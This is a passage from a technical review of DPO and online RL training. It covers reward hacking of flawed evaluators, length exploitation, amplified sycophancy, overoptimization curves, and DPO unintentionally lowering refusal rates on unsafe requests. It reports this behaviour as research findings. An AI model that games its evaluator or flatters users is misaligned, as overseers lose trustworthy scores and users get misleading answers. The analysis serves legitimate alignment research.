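The methods also differed in how far they let the model move from its starting point. Iterative DPO reset its reference model every round, so its penalty never measured the full distance from the starting model, and PPO's KL coefficient began at 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The more biased models also had higher win rates, so some of the apparent extra exploitation could be a side effect of learning more. But the win rates are hard to interpret because they come from a GPT-4 judge and are corrected for length but not for formatting. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs that differed only in bold text, it favoured the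 bold version 89.5% of the time. On mathematics, where formatting shouldn't matter, iterative DPO beat offline DPO by only about one point, and PPO did worse than the starting model.

### Differences among online methods

GRPO's results in the lie-detector study may not carry over to other online algorithms. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with two of these, DAPO and RLOO, on models that handle images as well as text. In models with 2 billion parameters, GRPO was far more resistant to reward hacking than either. At 8 billion, DAPO had the lowest hacking rate, 45.5%, while RLOO remained vulnerable. The paper suggests that GRPO's practice of comparing scores within a group dilutes extreme rewards and so slows exploitation. If that also holds for text-only models, Cundy and Gleave chose one of the safer online methods, and another might have done worse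 in their comparison with DPO.

Training can very quickly spread an already common exploit to nearly all of a model's answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a flawed automatic checker accepted 69.5% of the starting model's answers, though only 30.5% were correct. After GRPO training on 320 sampled responses, it accepted 99.4%, and only 2.2% were correct. The same pattern appeared in all five runs. The experiment didn't test offline training, but a fixed dataset from the starting model would also have contained wrong answers marked correct, because 56% of the answers the checker accepted from that model were wrong.

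Training on fresh responses doesn't always lead to visible exploitation. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no consistent sign of reward hacking over repeated rounds of DPO against a single reward model. However, it looks for hacking in scores on general benchmarks, which might not reveal a fault as specific as a preference for bold text.

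### A small bias in the labels can become a rule

In the lie-detector study, the labels favoured truthful responses on average across nearly the whole range of detectors, and DPO mostly followed that average. Following the average does not protect against an evaluator whose labels are wrong on average.

Suppose raters compare long and short answers that are equally good, and they pick the longer one in 60% of pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, the implied difference in reward is

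$$r(\text{long}) - r(\text{short}) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$$

Suppose also that the reference model gives long and short answers equally often. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{0.405/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this is

$$e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

so the share of long answers goes from 50% to about 98%. At $\beta = 0.5$ it would be 69%, and at $\beta = 1$ it would be 60%, the same as the raters' own rate. A slight tendency among the raters thus becomes something the model does almost every time. Collecting more pairs from the same raters doesn't help, because it only measures the 60% more precisely.

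This calculation applies equally to DPO and online RL, which share the same optimum. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that this optimum generally doesn't reproduce the raters' preference rates. Even at $\beta = 1$, a reference model that favors one of two responses skews the result, and replacing KL divergence with another distance measure doesn't remove the skew. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar argument about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the labels reward agreement with the user, a reward model can learn to reward agreement in general, and optimization then amplifies the sycophancy.

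DPO starts learning such a bias immediately. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which preferences depend on "core" features of a response, while "spurious" features merely correlate with being preferred. DPO can lower its loss using either kind. At the first training step every pair counts equally, so if preferred responses are longer on average, the first update already favours length in proportion to the average difference. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) credits this result to Moya and colleagues and also describes a second way the bias can arise. Even if preferred and rejected responses have the same average length, DPO can still learn to favour length if it correlates with a core feature from pair to pair. Balancing the averages in a dataset therefore doesn't fully prevent the bias.

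### Length exploitation under DPO

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) were the first to study the problem in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences. The preferred responses were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data and 8% longer in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of lengths in the data. Lower values of $\beta$ led to longer answers, as the 60% example would suggest.

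In a dialogue run at $\beta = 0.1$, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The GPT-4 win rate peaked at the same point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly learned to write longer answers, which GPT-4 also rates higher, and never learned subtler aspects of quality.

In the same study, DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the trained model's own answers. Someone who checked the implicit reward only on the dataset would have missed this dependence on length.

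In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended this analysis to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how well a linear fit to answer length explained each model's implicit reward on its own answers. Length explained more of the reward in the smallest model than in the larger two, and more when the KL penalty kept a model close to the reference model. They suggest that a model relies on the simplest feature available when its capacity is limited or when the penalty limits how far it can move from the reference.

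This is consistent with the finding that a lower $\beta$ makes answers longer. The fit measures how much of what the model has learned is explained by length, and a model held close to the reference may have changed little overall, but mostly in length. The result does mean that a strong KL penalty can't be relied on to filter out a simple bias in the labels, even though it kept models trained with GRPO honest in the lie-detector study.

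Neither length study includes online training, so they can't show whether it would have lengthened the answers more or less than DPO did. They do show that DPO can exploit a small bias in fixed labels without having any new responses judged.

Developers can correct for length once they know about it, but only because length is easy to identify and count. Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each extra token from the reward that DPO implicitly fits. The resulting models won up to 20% more often on dialogue and 15% more often on summaries than ordinary DPO models that wrote equally long answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss counts the extra text in longer responses, and reports better performance with outputs 10% to 40% shorter. But when Rafailov and colleagues added the length penalty to their own runs, overoptimization remained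 and may even have got worse, so length wasn't the only thing the models were exploiting. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) gives offline DPO a separate correction for each of the three problems in its title.

### A fault that nobody can find in the data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured sycophancy at successive stages of OLMo 3's training. OLMo 3 is an open model whose data includes pairs of responses from a large and a small Qwen model. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that the models could answer correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a flat demand for a correction. The sycophancy rate is how often the model switched to a wrong answer. For the 7-billion-parameter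 OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after offline DPO, then stayed about the same through online RL with automatically checked rewards.

In this case the offline stage introduced the fault. But this isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of training, because the evaluators differed. A check for correct answers doesn't reward a model for abandoning them. In the DPO data from the two Qwen models, the "evaluator" was a rule that the larger model's response always wins, and the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one.

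The rule caused most of the increase. When Blank and colleagues trained on only those pairs, the sycophancy rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's responses always won, it fell to 0.6%. Across 15 DPO runs with different pairs of source models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Six other preference losses, including IPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Supervised training on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase, which suggests the models learned mainly from the contrast between the two responses.

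Blank and colleagues then looked for the responsible pairs, a hard test of the claim that developers can inspect a fixed dataset and clean it. They found no example of a model giving in to a user who was wrong, and only 4% of the dataset was multi-turn conversations. An AI judge found that preferred and rejected responses agreed with the user about equally often. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that response was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Someone reading these pairs would probably conclude that they discourage sycophancy.

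Automatic filtering did no better. The filter compared each pair's effect on the model's internal activations with the change that DPO had caused. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce sycophancy, although in earlier work removing 30,000 had eliminated 63% of a different fault. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the dataset. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, less than 30% of the data, were enough to produce the full effect.

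*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) also concludes that pairs from a single combination of models carry systematic signals besides the intended preference, and that DPO learns them. Blank and colleagues got less sycophancy from pairs in which GPT-4.1 had chosen between responses from a pool of 23 models. The original DPO data for Tülu 3, another open model, came from a similar process. Training on it slightly reduced sycophancy, while replacing its responses with ones from the two Qwen models more than doubled the rate. These results cover only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. In these experiments, changing how the pairs were made helped, and that decision comes before there is a fixed dataset to inspect.

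## How offline training still overoptimizes

Offline training can also make a model worse if it goes on too long. In 2024, two research teams trained models on fixed preference data and tracked quality as the models moved away from their starting point. Both saw quality rise and then fall, much as Gao and colleagues had when they ran RL against a reward model. This complicates the safety argument, because offline training gives a model no chance to find the evaluator's mistakes by trial and error. But a fall in quality doesn't show that the model exploited the evaluator's mistakes.

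### Sixty-three combinations on Reddit summaries

The Pythia study by Rafailov and colleagues, which also produced some of the evidence on answer length, is mainly about this rise and fall. The team trained three models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. After supervised fine-tuning on the task, they trained each model on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, using each of DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$, for 63 combinations of model size, method and $\beta$. A low $\beta$ gives the model a wide "KL budget", or room to move away from the reference model.

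Each run made a single pass through the data. At several points during the run, the model summarized 256 posts it had not trained on, and GPT-4 compared each summary with the one in the dataset. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary.

With all three losses, win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then dropped. The same happened within single runs. At wide KL budgets, models did best after about a quarter of the data, or about 180 updates, and then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing. The learning rate was still ramping up for the first 150 of those updates. The peak came early, but its exact position is uncertain because the team measured win rates at only a few points in each run. Ordinary overfitting usually sets in when a model sees the same examples repeatedly, but here every pair was new to preference training when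 the model reached it.

IPO models degraded less than DPO and SLiC models. At the same $\beta$, IPO generally kept models closer to the reference model, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no decline. Larger models also degraded less. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference, started to decline almost immediately and did much worse than the other two.

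A win rate based on 256 comparisons has a margin of error of about six points, so any single measurement is weak evidence. The pattern is more convincing because it appears across losses and model sizes. The team also found it for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dialogue data.

The usual training statistics were poor predictors of the win rate. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but it vanished among models of the same size. The loss predicted the win rate no better. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) explains that an update may improve the model's ranking of a stored pair while also making the model more likely to write poor responses that the data doesn't cover, so that the loss improves while the win rate falls.

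### The fitted curve

Rafailov and colleagues found that their results fit the formula Gao and colleagues had used for RL:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

As before, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. $R(d)$ is quality at that distance, which Rafailov's team measured by GPT-4 win rate instead of a gold reward model's score. They fitted the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the results, and this $\beta$ is different from the one that sets the strength of the KL penalty in training. A larger $\alpha$ means a steeper early gain, and a larger $\beta$ means the gain runs out sooner.

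After its peak, the curve returns to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. Since $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence at that point is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. By this formula, a model that peaked at a KL divergence of 10 would have lost all its gains when the divergence reached about 74.

The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the results support a hump-shaped curve in general more than this particular formula. Online and offline training may also overoptimize for different reasons even if the same formula fits both. Rafailov's team suspects that offline training overoptimizes because the preference pairs leave the scores of most responses undetermined, so training can make responses likely that nobody compared.

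A newer result brings in the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much true quality can improve, given $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, increasing it further can't raise the limit. Because of the logarithm, doubling a large dataset adds only about 0.7 to the useful KL budget. The limit applies however developers use the comparisons, so it covers DPO as well as reward models. But it assumes that the quality of one response gives no information about the quality of another, which isn't true of real text.

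The team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best quality they reached grew roughly as the formula predicts. However, they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training one, so their results don't test DPO directly.

### The same loss online and offline

Rafailov's team didn't train any models online. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models both online and offline with the same IPO loss. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model to stand in for the truth. This "golden" preference model, with 11 billion parameters, relabeled four public datasets: one of summaries, one on helpfulness, one on harmlessness, and one from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

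For offline training, models with 770 million parameters learned directly from the golden labels. For online training, the team first fitted a proxy preference model of the same size to those labels. The proxy then judged pairs of responses that the current model had just written. Both kinds of training began with the same model and the same labels. To measure quality, the golden model compared each trained model's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, which was strong because it had trained online with the golden model as the evaluator.

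On all four datasets, both kinds of training improved the model at first and then made it worse. Online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on every dataset. Its lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. The team tried several learning rates, penalties and run lengths for offline training but only one setting for online training, so the comparison probably favoured the offline side. Models trained past the peak also got worse on harmlessness by the golden model's standard, and this result is the closest either study comes to measuring safety directly.

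In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) interpret these results as showing that offline methods also decline more than online ones. They attribute this to a penalty that becomes less effective as the model moves away from the stored responses. In their experiments, giving more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to write reduced the decline.

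As the model changed during online training, the proxy became less accurate at judging its new responses. Tang and colleagues think this partly explains why online quality eventually fell. That is what the safety argument predicts, but they report win rates only from the golden model, and measuring exploitation would also require the proxy's. Suppose the proxy gave an online model an 80% win rate and the golden model gave it 60%, while an offline model got 55% and 50%. The online model would be better but also more overrated. Tang's curves are compatible with this case and with one in which the offline model is more overrated.

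### The shuffled-data test

Online training may do better because it uses a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every response pair from an online run in its original order, along with the proxy's verdict on each. Training a fresh copy of the starting model on this record reproduces the online run, because the copy gets the same updates in the same order. The team then shuffled the record and trained on it offline, so that only the order of the data differed.

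Overall, training on the shuffled data did little better than ordinary offline training, although it came much closer to the online result on the Chatbot Arena data. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling clearly did. The range of responses alone therefore doesn't explain online training's advantage, at least with this loss and these small models. With larger models of 3 and 11 billion parameters, training on shuffled data came closer to matching online training on two of the three datasets tested. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly.

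The test also exposes a gap in the safety argument, because a fixed dataset can contain the results of an earlier search. Training on the shuffled dataset counts as offline, yet the dataset contains the responses that an online model found while training against the proxy, together with any mistakes the proxy made about them. The experiment doesn't show whether the offline models learned those mistakes, because the team again measured only the golden win rate.

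### Distance is not search

Both studies plot quality against KL divergence, which they treat as a limited quantity that training uses up. KL divergence measures only how far the model has moved, however it got there, and not how hard it has searched for responses that the evaluator likes.

Best-of-n sampling shows the difference. Picking the highest-scoring of $n$ responses gives a KL divergence of about

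$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

When the evaluator scores 8,192 responses, the largest number that Aouad and colleagues tried, the KL divergence is about 8. Suppose a developer instead trains a model by plain imitation to answer a prompt with one fixed sentence, which the reference model would have given once in 3,000 samples. The KL divergence is again about 8, since $\ln 3000 \approx 8$, but the evaluator has scored no responses.

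Online and offline runs compared at equal KL divergence can still differ in how much they search against the proxy. In a standard online run by Tang and colleagues, the proxy judged 32 new pairs at each of 4,000 updates, or 128,000 pairs in all, while in an offline run it judged none.

The model did no searching during offline training, so the decline there can't come from searching for the evaluator's mistakes. The online lead at equal KL divergence shows that the benefits of fresh responses outweighed the harm from the proxy's errors on these tasks, with a proxy of this quality. It doesn't show that search is harmless.

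### Visible decline and hidden exploitation

Training for too long can do two kinds of damage. In visible degradation, the responses get worse and a judge rates them lower. In hidden exploitation, the responses get worse but the judge rates them as highly as before, or higher. The safety argument is mainly about hidden exploitation, because developers can stop the run or go back to an earlier version when they see a model getting worse, but will probably release a model whose scores are rising.

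The curves from Rafailov and colleagues show that GPT-4, which took no part in the training, preferred the overtrained models' summaries less often. Because the study used GPT-4's verdicts as its measure of true quality, it can't detect summaries that exploit GPT-4. If the models had learned to fool GPT-4, the win rate would have stayed high and looked like success. The study also can't show whether the models exploited the people who compared the original summaries, because nobody asked those people to judge the new ones.

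In the other study, the online models were trained to score well on the proxy, and past the peak their scores from the golden model fell. The proxy's scores might not have shown this decline. This looks like exploitation that only a stronger evaluator can detect. Developers of real systems often have no evaluator stronger than the one they use in training, so they may see only its rising scores.

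The original evaluator can partly check an offline model, because the model never trained on that evaluator's judgments of new responses. A rater who labelled the dataset would probably notice if the finished model had started writing garbled summaries, but wouldn't notice a fault they had rewarded in the labels, such as flattery or false confidence. So the check is better at catching the kind of decline shown in these curves than errors the evaluator consistently makes.

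Neither study tests human weaknesses, so the results offer no direct evidence about responses that mislead people on questions they can't check. A reader can check a summary against a Reddit post in a minute or so, and Tang's experiments used two language models, one larger than the other, as the evaluator and the "truth".

### Evidence from larger models

The models in both studies are small and old by current standards. Later experiments show that larger models can also get worse under offline training, though not always in the same pattern.

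Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and scored their answers with a separate reward model. As training went on, DPO and IPO widened the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses. Widening the gap was harmless up to a point, but very wide gaps were associated with worse answers. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, answer quality fell mostly after 1,000 updates, about halfway through the data. IPO's resistance in the Pythia study therefore didn't fully carry over to these models.

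Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, went back to Reddit summaries with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared DPO at a low $\beta$ of 0.01 with two variants, χPO and their own SquaredPO, that replace the KL penalty with a different one. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
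|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

DPO barely improved the summaries in the first pass over the data, then made them much worse. Ordinary overfitting could explain part of this decline, since the model saw each pair up to four times. SquaredPO avoided the decline, which suggests that training on fixed data doesn't have to cause it, but its summaries were only about as good as those from before training.

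Other researchers have tried to soften the decline. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts the strength of the KL penalty during training and reports a higher peak than standard DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines several models and treats responses with high uncertainty pessimistically. It still describes overoptimization as a known weakness of DPO that can leave a model worse than it started.

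*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of runs, and its results are more mixed. The runs applied DPO to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, varying $\beta$ and the learning rate. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting gained 176 Elo points over the fine-tuned starting model, enough to win 73% of comparisons against it. The worst setting ended about 295 points below the best, or roughly 120 below the starting model.

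These results don't show that a wide KL budget is always harmful. On the main dataset, the lowest $\beta$ tested, 0.01, gave the best overall score at every model size. Perhaps the better runs used a learning rate low enough to keep the models from moving too far from the reference model, but the team didn't track KL divergence, so this is unconfirmed. The best settings also changed with the dataset. These experiments on larger models didn't repeat Tang's comparison with online training, so they are evidence about the offline decline but not about whether it is larger than the online one.

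In practice, developers deal with overoptimization by stopping training before it does harm. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that too much DPO made the model worse and that the best amount of data depended on the task. The developers therefore tried several dataset sizes and learning rates and kept the settings that did best on a set of development tests.

The choice of test matters because the loss predicts results poorly here, as it did for the Pythia models. When Mahadik and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, its results were on average about halfway between the best and the worst. For the smallest model, that setting had the worst chat quality. Test scores were far more useful. After 30% of training, they already ranked the settings much as they would at the end, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90.

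Shi and colleagues suggest two warning signs that don't require a judge. One is a fall in the total probability of the model's ten most likely next words, which makes its output more random. The other appears in how the model divides probability among those ten words. The division tends to become more even at first, and when probability starts to concentrate again, the model may be favouring words that don't belong in good answers.

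Mahadik's team used AI judges to measure chat quality and checked whether a second judge would rank the settings the same way. For models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the correlations between the two judges were 0.90 or higher. The rankings are therefore unlikely to reflect one judge's quirks, but the team points out that both judges could share a bias.

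## Why offline training drifts towards responses nobody compared

A preference dataset typically holds two responses to each prompt, but a language model could write vastly more. Probabilities must sum to one, so any probability that the compared responses lose goes to responses outside the dataset. The DPO loss barely controls which of those responses gain it, so offline training can make a model worse even though it never searches for the evaluator's mistakes.

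### What the loss leaves open

The loss for a pair depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Suppose a model gives the preferred response 60% of the time, the rejected one 30%, and other responses 10%. If training divides the first two probabilities by 100, both log-ratios fall by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, so their difference and the loss stay the same. But the responses that nobody compared now have 99.1% of the probability, up from 10%.

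Rafailov and colleagues reduce the problem to one prompt with three possible responses. In the dataset, $y_1$ beat $y_2$ once and $y_2$ beat $y_1$ once, and $y_3$ never appeared. If $d$ is the difference between the log-ratios of $y_1$ and $y_2$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta d) - \log \sigma(-\beta d)$$

The loss is lowest at $d = 0$, where it equals $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, any trained model that also gives them equal probability reaches this minimum. A model with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore fits the data exactly as well as one with (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), which almost always gives the response that nobody judged.

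The general proof works the same way:

1. List the log-ratios of all possible responses to all prompts as one long vector.
2. Turn each stored pair into a row with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the row by the vector gives the difference that enters the loss.
3. There are far more possible responses than rows, so many changes to the vector leave every difference as it was.
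4. Some of these changes make compared responses less likely. Giving the freed probability to a response outside the dataset brings the total back to one without affecting the loss.

If the loss has a minimum and the dataset allows such changes, the loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on unseen responses. Training won't necessarily end at a bad one. In the three-response case, $d$ is zero at the start, so training on both pairs together wouldn't move the model.

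Rafailov and colleagues saw the drift in a small experiment. They trained a simple network to choose one of three actions at each step of a short sequence, fine-tuned it on a preferred sequence, and then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all made both sequences in the pair less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside it.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, work out where training moves probability in a model that ignores word order. Suppose the preferred response is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the dog sat". The shared words cancel, so training only raises the probability of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". With enough training, the model gives "cat cat cat" a higher probability than either sentence. Real language models account for word order, but the example shows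 how a model can learn the difference between two responses and still lose what made both sensible.

### Why the KL penalty does not prevent the drift

KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities, taken over the trained model's own responses, so online training estimates it from fresh samples. If the trained model gives some response half the time and the reference model gives it once in a million, that response appears in about half the samples with a log-ratio of about 13, and the penalty is large. Offline DPO computes log-ratios only for stored responses, so it applies no penalty to this response if it isn't in the dataset.

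A higher $\beta$ can slow this drift but doesn't prevent it. Most pairs have only one label, and Bradley-Terry fits a single label best by treating the preferred response as certain to win, which implies an infinite difference in reward. Fisch and colleagues consider the case where pairs share no responses and the model can adjust each response's probability separately. In that case, for any $\beta$, the loss keeps falling as the rejected responses' probabilities approach zero, while the preferred responses' probabilities can be anything above zero. Stopping training early helps, but pairs of similar responses deteriorate sooner than pairs of distinct ones, so no stopping point is ideal for both.

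Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe the coverage that DPO would need. They assume that the stored responses come from the reference model. Global coverage means that for every model $\pi$ that training could produce,

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

If training could produce any model, including one that always gives the same response, then $C = 1{,}000$ would require the reference model to give every possible response with probability at least 1/1,000. A prompt could then have at most 1,000 possible responses, which is far too few for ordinary text.

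Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO can fail without global coverage. In their example, the reference model can produce $y_1$ and $y_2$ but never $y_3$. Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards that are 0.05 too low for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. The errors cancel when the two are compared, so the model still predicts the preference perfectly. But at $\beta = 0.1$, each response gets only $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of its proper probability, and the remaining 39% of the total goes to $y_3$. The KL divergence is infinite because the reference model never produces $y_3$. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the KL divergence would be finite but could still be very large.

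Online RL needs coverage only of models within a KL divergence of $2R/\beta$ from the reference model, where $R$ is the largest score the reward model can give. The penalty on fresh samples keeps training inside that region. But the region can be large. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20, which would allow a model to always give a response that the reference model gives about twice in a billion samples. The theorem therefore gives online RL a better guarantee against drift but doesn't rule out serious exploitation.

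Song and colleagues also built a hybrid method called HyPO. It applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and samples new responses from the current model only to estimate the KL penalty, so no evaluator judges them. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, HyPO had a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69 for DPO, and a GPT-4 win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4%. The win rate was still below published results for PPO.

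Online training normally uses fresh responses both to measure drift and to collect the evaluator's verdicts. Only the verdicts can expose the model to new evaluator mistakes. HyPO uses fresh responses only to measure drift, so developers can get some of the protection against drift without giving the model more chances to exploit the evaluator.

### When training on refusals reduces refusals

Moving probability to responses outside the dataset isn't always harmful. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses lie on a line in the model's representation, with $y_2$ halfway between $y_1$ and $y_3$. The data compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $y_2$ wins. The model learns the direction from $y_1$ to $y_2$, so it raises the probability of $y_3$ most. If the three responses start out equally likely, their probabilities might become 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred response, $y_2$,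 is now less likely, but the model has improved if $y_3$ is the best of the three. If $y_3$ is the worst, the same update makes the model much worse, and there is no way to know from the comparison of $y_1$ and $y_2$ which is the case.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when training lowers the loss but makes preferred responses less likely. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because variants such as the lower-case "yes" became more likely instead.

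Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents each word as a vector, and DPO pushes the model's output along the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so the subtraction removes much of what makes "No" negative. The remaining direction can match "Yes" better than it matches "No".

The same thing happened when the team tried to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every prompt in the training portion of SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and the team treated refusals as the preferred responses. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from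 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs compared similar answers, such as "No" and "Never". Training only on these pairs also lowered the refusal rates, as did training only on pairs with two non-refusals.

This safety failure didn't involve exploiting an evaluator. The judge preferred refusals, as the developers wanted, yet the models became less likely to refuse. Choosing at random between two responses of the same type led to similar results, so the reward model's preference among refusals didn't cause the failure either. The models had generated the responses themselves, which shows that using a model's own responses doesn't prevent drift if nobody generates new ones.

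Razin and colleagues didn't compare this with online training. But if the same judge had evaluated new responses during training, it would have scored the newly compliant answers below refusals, and training would have made them less likely. Online feedback can amplify an evaluator's errors, but it can also correct drift that has other causes.

In this case, developers could also solve the problem by filtering the data before training. The team measured how similar the two responses in each pair were in the model's internal representations, using what they call the CHES score:

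$$\text{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^- \rangle - \lVert h^+ \rVert^2$$

Here $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected responses. On general preference data, training on sets of pairs with higher scores lowered the preferred responses' probability more. For the refusal data, the team adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on those pairs raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the preferred response's probability, also prevented that probability from dropping, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. The DPO runs in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector study included such a term, so plain DPO might have drifted more in that study.

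Reading the pairs wouldn't have revealed the danger, since a dataset full of refusals looks ideal for teaching a model to refuse. The score depends on both the text and the model, so a dataset that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

### One misleading comparison

Chance can mislead offline training even when the evaluator is right on average. Under Bradley-Terry, a response that is one point worse than another still wins 27% of the time. Repeated comparisons would reveal the true difference, but if people compare the two only once, there is a 27% chance that the data will show the worse response with one win and no losses.

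In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish two resulting errors. In "Type I reward hacking", a poor response wins a rare comparison by chance and the model learns to favour it. In "Type II reward hacking", a good response loses a rare comparison by chance, and a model that often gave that response before training learns to avoid it.

They prove that both errors can happen with only three possible responses and true quality between 0 and 1. In their first construction, more than half of the data covers the best responses, yet DPO has about a 10% chance of ending more than 0.15 below the best model available. In the second, the starting model is already the best available, and DPO has about a 10% chance of making it worse by more than 0.1. Neither result depends on $\beta$. IPO has the same weaknesses, at least for some settings.

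Neither error involves a search for the evaluator's mistakes, although Rashidinejad and Tian call both reward hacking. The good response that lost by bad luck wasn't even overrated. Judging these responses again would usually correct the errors, and online training with a human rater or AI judge does this whenever the model produces them. A reward model fitted to the same pairs can't be relied on to correct them, because it may have learned the chance result as a real preference.

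### Failure with complete coverage

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can fail even with complete coverage and unlimited data. They doubt whether DPO could produce the faulty implicit reward in the proof by Song and colleagues. Their own example avoids that objection by following DPO to the exact minimum of its loss. DPO fails there because the model can't represent the true rewards.

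The example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has only one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. All three start with a probability of one third. Raising the probability of the first response always lowers that of the second, which has the highest true reward.

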